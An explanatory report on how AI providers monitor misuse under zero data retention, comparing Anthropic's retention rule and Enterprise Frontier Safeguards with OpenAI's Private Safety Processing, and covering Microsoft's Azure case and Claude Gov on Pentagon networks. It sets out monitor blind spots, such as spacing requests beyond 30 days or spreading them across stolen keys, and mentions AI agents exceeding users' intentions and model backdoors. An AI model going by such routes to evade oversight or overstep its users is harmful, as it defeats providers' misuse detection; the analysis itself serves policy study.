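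A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright case. The order covered chats that ChatGPT users had deleted and API data that OpenAI would normally have removed within 30 days. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but it had to keep saving new data until late September. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their prompts and outputs.

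### What a monitor loses when it sees one request at a time

Under ZDR, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider then discards the text and can't compare it with other requests.

A calculation illustrates how much this comparison can add. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each request in an account's history. One such request is barely suspicious, but by Bayes' rule *n* of them multiply the odds that the account is hostile by 1.2ⁿ.

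| Requests the monitor can link | The odds grow by a factor of | Odds that the account is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 100,000 |
| 10 | 6.2 | About 6 to 100,000 |
| 63 | About 97,000 | About even |
| 100 | About 83 million | About 830 to 1 |

A provider that closed accounts after ten such requests would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time, but one that waited for a hundred linked requests would almost always be right.

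The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the account is hostile, seeing one request doesn't help us predict the next. This overstates how well the monitor works, because real requests come in runs. A security engineer testing her own company's network might send a hundred suspicious-looking requests in an afternoon, all for the same innocent reason. After the first few, the rest add little evidence, but the formula counts each one in full. If the hundred requests were worth only 20 independent ones, the odds that the account was hostile would be about 38 to 100,000. The result is also sensitive to the ratio. If the true figure were 1.1 instead of 1.2, a hundred independent requests would leave only a 12% chance that the account was hostile.

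Taken literally, the example doesn't require storing prompts. The monitor could keep one number for each account, multiply it by 1.2 after each request, and delete the text. The argument for keeping the text is that the best evidence often lies in how requests fit together. A provider that only scores each request before deleting it can't connect a login in one session with the theft of the password in another. That pattern appeared in the operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic cites in support of its monitoring. Stored text also lets a provider search past requests for a technique it has only just learned about. Published experiments generally find that monitors reading linked requests catch more misuse split across requests than monitors reading each request alone.

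### The rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic's rule applies to what it calls covered models, which are substantially more capable than earlier generations and could do more harm if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

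The rule applies to these models on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. It changed nothing for consumers or for businesses without ZDR, because Anthropic or its cloud partners already had standard retention terms for them. Customers with ZDR could keep it on older models. To use a covered model, they had to turn on retention, but could do so in a single workspace. According to AWS, a request to Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock fails with an error if the account is set to zero retention, so a customer can't accidentally agree to storage by choosing a new model.

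Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, none of the company's staff can read the data it holds. If an automated system flags a conversation for potential harm, a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled path, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter or suppress. Eligible organisations can also add their own encryption keys and receive records of access.

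Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A court order like the one against OpenAI could therefore extend that period indefinitely.

Amazon, which stores the Bedrock data itself, has less consistent terms. In its abuse detection guide, AWS limits human review to traffic that its classifiers flag, but in its data retention guide, it tells customers that it may review the content of any request to Fable 5. A lawyer deciding whether privileged documents can go into a prompt would need to know which guide is correct.

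Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company argues only for storing data for "a meaningful period of time". The length matters because a patient attacker can spread requests out. In the example above, an attacker who sent one request every three days would need 300 days to send a hundred, and any 30-day period would contain only ten. The odds in that period would never rise above about 6 to 100,000. A longer period would catch more of these attackers but would also leave more confidential text in storage.

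### Customers' objections and the temporary exemption

Anthropic predicted in a company report that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI did not follow, and continued to offer zero data retention to eligible customers on its most advanced models.

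Businesses in regulated industries generally accepted the security argument but found it hard to use models that required data retention. Others were angry about how the change was introduced. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had released the new models and the retention requirement together without warning, even though lawyers and compliance staff need time to review such a change. It also asked whether customers could trust Anthropic to resist pressure from the US Department of Defense to hand over their data. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic indicated that retention would be normal for frontier models, which was unwelcome to teams that had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from the model's provider.

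Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release. But that framework is voluntary and covers models, not customers' prompts, so the match is weak evidence of a connection.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that monitors records stored by the customer. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic later added Fable 5.2. This exemption from the 30-day rule covers a customer's own internal applications, though it can be extended to business customers of certain products built on Claude. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock, the exemption ends on 31 December 2026 under terms that AWS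 wrote before EFS opened.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for the rule. In the same September announcement, the company said it was not sufficient to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it, yet it returned to roughly that practice for exempt customers. Anthropic could choose these customers, and a large bank is less likely than an anonymous account to be planning an attack. But Anthropic also wanted retention to detect stolen business credentials, and a thief can steal those from a reputable company too.

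### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Suppose a bank has signed up and its programmers use Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own platform.

A programmer's request goes to the model as usual, and the real-time classifiers still check it. The prompt and answer then move into cloud storage the bank controls, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. Metz reports that the bank still has to keep the records for 30 days. It can use Amazon's or Google's storage, and support for Claude on Microsoft's cloud is due later.

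The bank holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. But according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's documentation describes a protected format that the customer's own team can't read directly. The records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. Providers often don't show customers a model's full reasoning, which may be one reason for using this format.

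Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic software run by the cloud service does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The software searches across many requests for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Help Net Security reports that it can also catch AI agents exceeding their users' intentions, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment.

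If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but includes none of their text. The bank can feed these cases into the system it already uses for other security alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert and some metadata, but can't open the transcripts.

The bank's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi advises customers to assign a team that can respond within seven calendar days. It isn't clear how the team reads transcripts in a sealed format. It may use the codes to find the same conversations in the bank's own records, in which case a customer that keeps poor records will have trouble investigating.

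The bank can then stop an agent, replace a stolen key or discipline an employee. Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy and block requests in real time. Published accounts of EFS do not specify what Anthropic does if the bank misses the deadline or gives an unconvincing explanation. Some attackers break in within hours, so the bank would have to treat every serious alert as urgent, including at weekends.

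Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storage and data transfers. Turow expects those charges to be insignificant.

According to Abdullahi, EFS does not cover uploaded files, batch processing results, the containers in which Claude runs code, or session data from Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents. Workspaces configured for US health-privacy law can't use EFS. Anthropic may still hold data from excluded features, so a company that signs up because of its agents should check which service runs them.

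More than 100 customers helped Anthropic design EFS, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. Their support is good evidence that the design meets the confidentiality needs of big regulated companies, but weaker evidence that it suits a small software firm with no staff to monitor an alert queue.

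### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives much the same reason as Anthropic for looking at requests together, and adds the example of an agent that continues to act after a user has told it to stop. It also mentions, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content.

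When customers have ZDR, their prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store this data itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In either case, OpenAI's automated systems analyze related interactions together. In a separate post, OpenAI says these systems discard the data afterward and keep only a narrow signal about any abuse they detect.

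The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns the category and severity. OpenAI staff can't see the content, even after a flag. OpenAI then decides whether to enforce its policies, for example by restricting access. A customer that wants to appeal or explain its activity can investigate using its own records and choose to share relevant material. The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images still applies.

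| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and outputs | Anthropic, or the cloud company on its own service | The customer | The customer; OpenAI is developing encrypted storage as an alternative |
| Who holds the keys | Whoever stores the data, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
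| Who runs the scans | Anthropic or the cloud company | Software from Anthropic, which the cloud company operates on some platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the content | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Who can read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
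| Who can act | The provider and the customer | The customer, and Anthropic without seeing the content | The customer, and OpenAI without seeing the content |

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI still had different policies. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position for eligible customers.

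The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system covers eligible business and API customers and leaves consumer ChatGPT plans unchanged. It began rolling out in September, but in late November only a small group of companies could use it, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI also promised a technical white paper in September, but none appears to be public as of early December, so outsiders have to judge the design largely from announcements and interviews.

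### Private inference

Under EFS and Private Safety Processing, the provider's machines still handle readable prompts while the model writes an answer. OpenAI wants to prevent this exposure with what it calls Private Inference. It uses confidential computing, in which special hardware isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including from the people who operate it. Before sending anything, the customer's software can use remote attestation to obtain a signed statement from the hardware of exactly which program is running.

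OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced on 25 November that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is still in alpha and that OpenAI is adding computing capacity for a wider release but has not given a date. OpenAI first presented it at its developer conference on 29 September, when it expected to offer a preview in the autumn.

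Private Inference would make Private Safety Processing more important. If OpenAI can't see a prompt even while the model is answering it, its staff can't watch live traffic instead when the automated monitor fails. Any classifier that checks the text would also have to run inside the protected hardware or on the customer's side.

### Software that reads what staff cannot

All these designs depend on a program that reads confidential text. A bank that won't show its merger plans to Anthropic's employees still has to let Anthropic's software read them, and trust that the software does nothing else with them.

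There are good reasons to prefer the software, which doesn't gossip or trade on inside information and can be limited to very little output. If OpenAI's signal had 20 categories and five levels of severity, for example, each alert could carry only one of 100 messages, far too few to pass on the contents of a contract. But the customer needs some way to confirm that nothing else leaves the system, and Gogia sees verification as the difficulty. He considers the architecture itself entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep.

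Remote attestation would help because it identifies the exact program that is running, but it also makes updates harder. A provider that discovers a new form of misuse wants to change its monitor the same day, but each change produces a program that the customer hasn't checked. The customer could insist on inspecting every update, which would delay protection, or accept anything the provider has signed, which would require much of the trust that attestation was supposed to replace. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges of such systems, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom each part has to trust.

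Customers who control the storage and keys could also interfere with the monitoring software. If a bank withdrew the software's permission to decrypt the records, or a careless administrator deleted them, the software could not scan them. The provider could then suspend access to the model until scanning resumed, which seems a reasonable condition for letting customers hold the data. Neither company's announcement addresses this case.

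### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is a victim. When a thief uses a bank's API key, the bank wants to know, and it can check more easily than Anthropic whether the programmer named in the record was on holiday that day. The same is true when an employee misuses the company's account or an agent does something nobody asked for.

Customer-held logs work badly if the customer runs the harmful operation. A front company would receive a notice that the monitor had detected the operation, along with the codes of the transcripts that revealed it. The company could then tell Anthropic that its staff had been testing their own defences, and Anthropic would not have the text of the transcripts to check this claim.

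Both companies reduce this risk by limiting who is eligible, and Anthropic adds that the customer's reviewers already have the training and clearance to handle the material. This addresses confidentiality but doesn't ensure that the customer is honest. The stronger reply is that the provider also gets a signal. OpenAI can use its signal to decide on enforcement, and Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access without proving anything from the transcripts. A provider could reasonably cut off a customer after three alerts for biological weapons and three bland explanations, though it would have much less evidence than Anthropic had in the 2025 espionage case.

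Misuse spread across several customers may also be harder to detect. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to correlate data across accounts, but under EFS each customer's records sit in separate storage under separate keys. Suppose a thief has stolen keys from ten companies and sends ten requests through each. Using the figures above, the odds of an attack would be about 830 to 1 for a monitor that could link all hundred requests, but about 6 to 100,000 for one that saw only a single company's ten. The provider could compare alerts from different customers, but evidence this weak might not trigger any. The announcements don't explain whether either system can link requests across customers.

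### False alarms and detection rates

Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose again that one account in 100,000 is hostile, and that a monitor catches every attacker but wrongly flags one ordinary account in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each attacker it catches, and someone has to review all the flagged accounts to tell them apart.

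Under Anthropic's original rule, its own reviewers could read a flagged conversation and dismiss the alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under EFS, the reviewer works for the customer. Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI's design, telling CBINEWS that zero retention had moved the burden of investigation without removing it.

Suppose a drug company's research on a toxin triggers a high-severity alert, OpenAI restricts its account, and the company appeals. The quickest way to prove the work legitimate would be to show OpenAI the prompts, but these may contain the trade secrets that led the company to choose ZDR. The company could send a summary or remove the sensitive parts, but OpenAI would then have to trust the edited version. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* found few details about how the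 system would handle false positives. OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts with their own information and decide what to share.

Customer-held records also make it harder for the provider to improve its monitor. Anthropic promises not to use EFS data to train models or classifiers. After the 2025 espionage campaign, it could learn from its own logs. With EFS, it learns the type of harm and what the customer chooses to report. It may therefore find it harder to work out why the monitor raised a false alarm or how to recognise a new technique.

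Neither company is known to have published detection rates for these systems. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS during private testing, but their public endorsements concern control of data, not what share of attacks the scans caught. Anthropic has not disclosed how much traffic the software analyzes at once or how often the 15-minute scans run, both of which would affect that share. Either company could measure detection rates without reading customers' prompts by running mock attacks from test accounts alongside ordinary work and counting how many attacks and how many harmless accounts the monitor flags.

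## Microsoft and the Israeli military's use of Azure

Unlike a provider with a zero-retention customer, Microsoft had the Israeli defence ministry's files on its servers, but its privacy commitments to customers kept it from opening them. In May 2025 it reported that it had found no misuse. Four months later, Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's storage and AI services without looking at the files, after journalists described a huge store of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, its cloud platform.

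### The first review

Microsoft sold Israel's defence ministry software, engineering help, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) cites an Associated Press investigation from early that year, which found that the military's use of commercial AI products had grown nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own AI targeting systems.

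Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm that it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

The review behind this finding did not cover how customers use Microsoft's software on their own servers, which Microsoft acknowledged it cannot see. It also left out the government cloud work that the ministry ran with other providers, which Microsoft could not see either. Cindy Cohn, who led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the statement but wanted to know how the military was using Microsoft's AI on government servers, which Microsoft had just said it could not see. Microsoft did not tell the Associated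 Press whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military during the review.

### The phone calls stored by Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. It concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and aimed for "a million calls an hour".

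Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure. By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The journalists compared this to about 200 million hours of audio. They could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

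Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's cloud archive had helped the military plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Both claims rest on anonymous testimony, whereas documents also support the claims about storage.

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. One intelligence source thought that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary must have guessed about the surveillance, since they knew that the unit had run out of storage space and that the files were audio. The army went further and said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft reported the following month.

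### The second review and the cut-off

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August to examine the Guardian's allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting. This included evidence of the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions belonging to one unit, including some storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* cites reporting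 that Microsoft's internal data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

The rest of the relationship continued, including Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. Microsoft has not disclosed how many subscriptions it disabled. A group of Microsoft investors later said the Israeli military had at least 635 active subscriptions.

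In May, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University compared Microsoft's terms of use to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it may do with its tanks. Microsoft could switch off Azure subscriptions because it ran the servers, whereas a manufacturer can't switch off a tank after delivery. The comparison better fits software on the military's own machines, such as an AI model on a closed military network.

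### What Microsoft could tell from its business records

A cloud company has to know what each customer uses in order to send a bill. Its staff also write to customers and to each other about what the customer wants to build. Records like these support some conclusions much better than others:

| Question | Could Microsoft tell from its business records? |
|---|---|
| Which part of the ministry held a subscription? | Often, from account details and correspondence |
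| How much data did it store, and in which country? | Yes |
| Which AI services did it use, and how heavily? | Yes |
| Were the files recordings of civilians' phone calls? | Only if someone had written about it |
| Did AI transcribe or translate a particular call correctly? | No |
| Did the result contribute to an arrest or airstrike? | Almost certainly not |

If a hospital and an intelligence unit each bought 10,000 hours of Arabic transcription, their bills would look the same. To tell the two customers apart, Microsoft would need other evidence, such as an email in which an engineer mentions intercepted calls. Microsoft has not published any such message.

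The Guardian's sources described military recordings on Dutch servers, and Microsoft's records showed the ministry using storage in the Netherlands along with AI services. A large store of data there could have an innocent explanation, and an anonymous source could be wrong, but each piece of evidence made the other more credible. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026. The summary doesn't include the ministry's answer.

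This seems a reasonable basis for suspending a service, since a supplier needs less proof to drop a customer than a court needs to convict someone. But it doesn't establish what the AI services did. In its public statements about the ministry, Microsoft doesn't mention whether its abuse monitoring for hosted OpenAI models covered the military's use.

Covington's findings did not change between September and the end of its work. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that nobody on the investigation examined the data, so it is still unknown exactly what Azure held and how the military used it. Some critics nevertheless attribute a firmer finding to Microsoft than it published. Amnesty International, for example, said the investigation found that the unit stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians. That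 is a fair inference from the cut-off, but Microsoft has confirmed only "elements" of the reporting.

### Why the first review missed it

Customer confidentiality doesn't fully explain why the first review failed, because the journalists relied partly on Microsoft's own documents. In 2023, its staff estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The reviewers could have learned of a project that size without opening any of the ministry's files.

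Microsoft's first reviewers may have asked the wrong people or not received full answers. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some of the Israeli staff were former members of Unit 8200. The Israeli newspaper Globes, cited by The Decoder, reported that Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Microsoft's own summary doesn't discuss this, so deliberate concealment is plausible but not established.

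Microsoft's explanation is that the Guardian raised "additional and precise allegations". Checking a claim about one unit, one kind of file and one country is easier than searching for harm in general, but an investigator looking into sales to a military at war could still have started by asking which units stored the most data and why.

Employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests in 2025, and the investors argue that this may discourage others from reporting problems internally. IHRB attributes Microsoft's eventual action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to internal criticism. But the journalists' sources included people from Microsoft,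 so the company's leadership seems to have learned through a newspaper what some of them knew.

### The case for leaving customers' files closed

Smith defended the decision not to read the ministry's files by saying that privacy is a fundamental right and that customers must be able to trust Microsoft's services. The same rule protects a hospital's patient records, a company's designs and a government's negotiating position from the business that stores them. If a serious allegation in the press were enough to open a customer's files, an allegation against a newspaper could expose its confidential sources to its cloud provider. Reading the ministry's files would also have exposed Palestinians' recorded conversations to another group of strangers.

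The rule protects the organisation that rents the storage, but not the people in the recordings, who have no contract with Microsoft and probably no idea that it holds their calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A customer whose staff never talk to journalists could therefore misuse the service for years.

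A provider can learn more about a customer's purpose without reading its files. Microsoft did this after 7 October, when Israel asked for emergency help in finding hostages and the company considered requests individually, approving some and refusing others. Microsoft could also require inspections by an independent auditor as a condition of sensitive contracts. An intelligence agency might well refuse, but Microsoft would know that before it began storing the agency's data.

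### Changes to Microsoft's checks on customers

Microsoft has mostly changed what it asks before a sale and what its employees can report afterwards. By November 2025 it had opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns about the use of its technology, including anonymously. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) presented this to shareholders along with other steps on human rights.

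The June 2026 summary added stricter reviews before national security contracts, periodic policy reviews as circumstances change, and more guidance for employees. Microsoft is also re-examining how it manages security clearances in some countries, which could matter a great deal if local staff with clearances know things about a customer that they can't tell headquarters. The summary doesn't describe the problem in those terms.

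None of these steps involves new technical monitoring. The investors complain that the steps also lack deadlines. They also object that the summary takes no responsibility for harm and doesn't address whether surveillance data contributed to targeting decisions. Access Now's *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* describes a joint letter in which five rights groups asked for the review's findings.

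Microsoft's board had already rejected a request for an outside review of its checks. At the December 2025 shareholder meeting, a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud products won more than 26% of the vote, according to GeekWire. The board called the report unnecessary, saying Microsoft already had a robust programme that third parties had evaluated, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza related human rights review proposal* (2025). JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, opposed the proposal, saying it was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. Shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026, and the board again recommends rejecting it.

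### Where the data and the work went

JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* relays the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 quickly moved its data out of the Netherlands after the August article, before Microsoft had finished its second review. The data reportedly went to Amazon's AWS. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions 50 days after the article, so the unit may have lost access to storage it had already emptied. Microsoft's summary mentions only an apparent plan to move the data to a competitor.

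Microsoft's wider relationship with the Israeli military has shrunk but not ended. In May 2026, Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after the internal investigation, and that Microsoft France would temporarily manage the subsidiary. By then, military technology units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* cites a Middle East Eye report of a software licence deal that runs until 2027, so Globes and Middle East Eye may be describing different agreements.

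Amazon was already storing other Israeli military data. In November 2026, the Guardian reported from leaked documents that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to AWS in early 2024 to analyse with Amazon's facial recognition service. The uploads came more than a year before Microsoft's cut-off, so they were not part of the data that Unit 8200 moved. IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* notes that the documents don't establish what accuracy thresholds the military used or whether the software determined any particular arrest. AWS, like Microsoft, said it had no "visibility" into what its customers run.

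Amazon also seems to have less freedom to act than Microsoft did. Amazon and Google serve the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus. According to The New Arab's *Israel uploaded 3.5m images of Palestinians to Amazon facial recognition system*, which cites the Guardian, the contract prevents both companies from unilaterally restricting the government's or military's access, even if a customer breaks the companies' terms of service. If the phone calls are now on Amazon's servers under that contract, Amazon could find the same kind of evidence in its billing records but have no right to cut the unit off.

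## Claude on US classified networks: a provider without access

Microsoft could switch off the Israeli military's subscriptions because it ran the servers. When the US military used Claude on classified networks, Anthropic could neither see what the military asked nor turn the model off after handing it over. The Pentagon accused Anthropic in early 2026 of being a potential saboteur, and these details became public when Anthropic responded in court by describing how little control it had.

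### The dispute over two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), these models handle classified material better than the commercial version, which may refuse to work with it.

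The usage policy for the Pentagon's models permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

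Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. On 3 March he formally designated the company a risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears cases under the second law.

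### What Anthropic handed over

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the arrangement. Anthropic gave each model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested it before anyone used it in operations. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responded to their feedback and requests but did not run or supervise the tests.

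The deployed model was static, and Anthropic could not patch it as a company might patch ordinary software. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, which had to pass the same tests and get the Pentagon's approval before replacing the old one. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic also could not respond to a new attack by changing a classifier, as it can on its commercial service. Nor could it cut off access, as it did when it got AWS to cut off every user of Fable 5 three days after launch.

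Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block prompts or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic could not read the scores, so only someone on the government's side could act on them.

| Layer of protection | Commercial Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on Pentagon networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model and decides when to replace it | Anthropic trains the model; the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
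| Classifiers | Anthropic can steer or block some requests | Anthropic cannot operate or access any |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can review stored use, subject to its retention terms | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can investigate breaches and close accounts | Anthropic has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it |

Most of this account comes from sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector business, who had an interest in showing that the company was harmless. But the Pentagon controlled the networks and had a strong motive to produce evidence of any hidden connection, and it produced none. Together, the declarations and the lack of contrary evidence are strong support for the account, especially for a classified system that outsiders can't inspect.

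Anthropic had no access of its own to a deployed model, but the Pentagon could grant access to Anthropic's staff. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, pointed out in a later declaration that Anthropic had engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers could reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and would then work under its oversight.

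### The charge of sabotage

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He gave three main technical reasons for concern:

- Remote disabling: Anthropic might shut Claude off, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits.
- Drift: Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.
- Hidden bias: the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" that could contain biases or backdoors it didn't know about.

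Neither the memo nor anything else in the government's record explained how Anthropic could disable Claude remotely, and under the arrangement Lin described, Anthropic could not do so.

Michael's concern about drift also seems to rest on a misunderstanding, because a static model doesn't absorb new data from its maker. But new uses could cause the kind of drift that practitioners described to NIST. For example, a model that the Pentagon had tested on summarising reports might perform badly once officers began asking it to compare satellite images, and only the Pentagon and its contractors would be able to notice.

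The concern about hidden bias is harder to dismiss, because nobody can inspect a model's weights and list everything it will do. But this applies to every large language model, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

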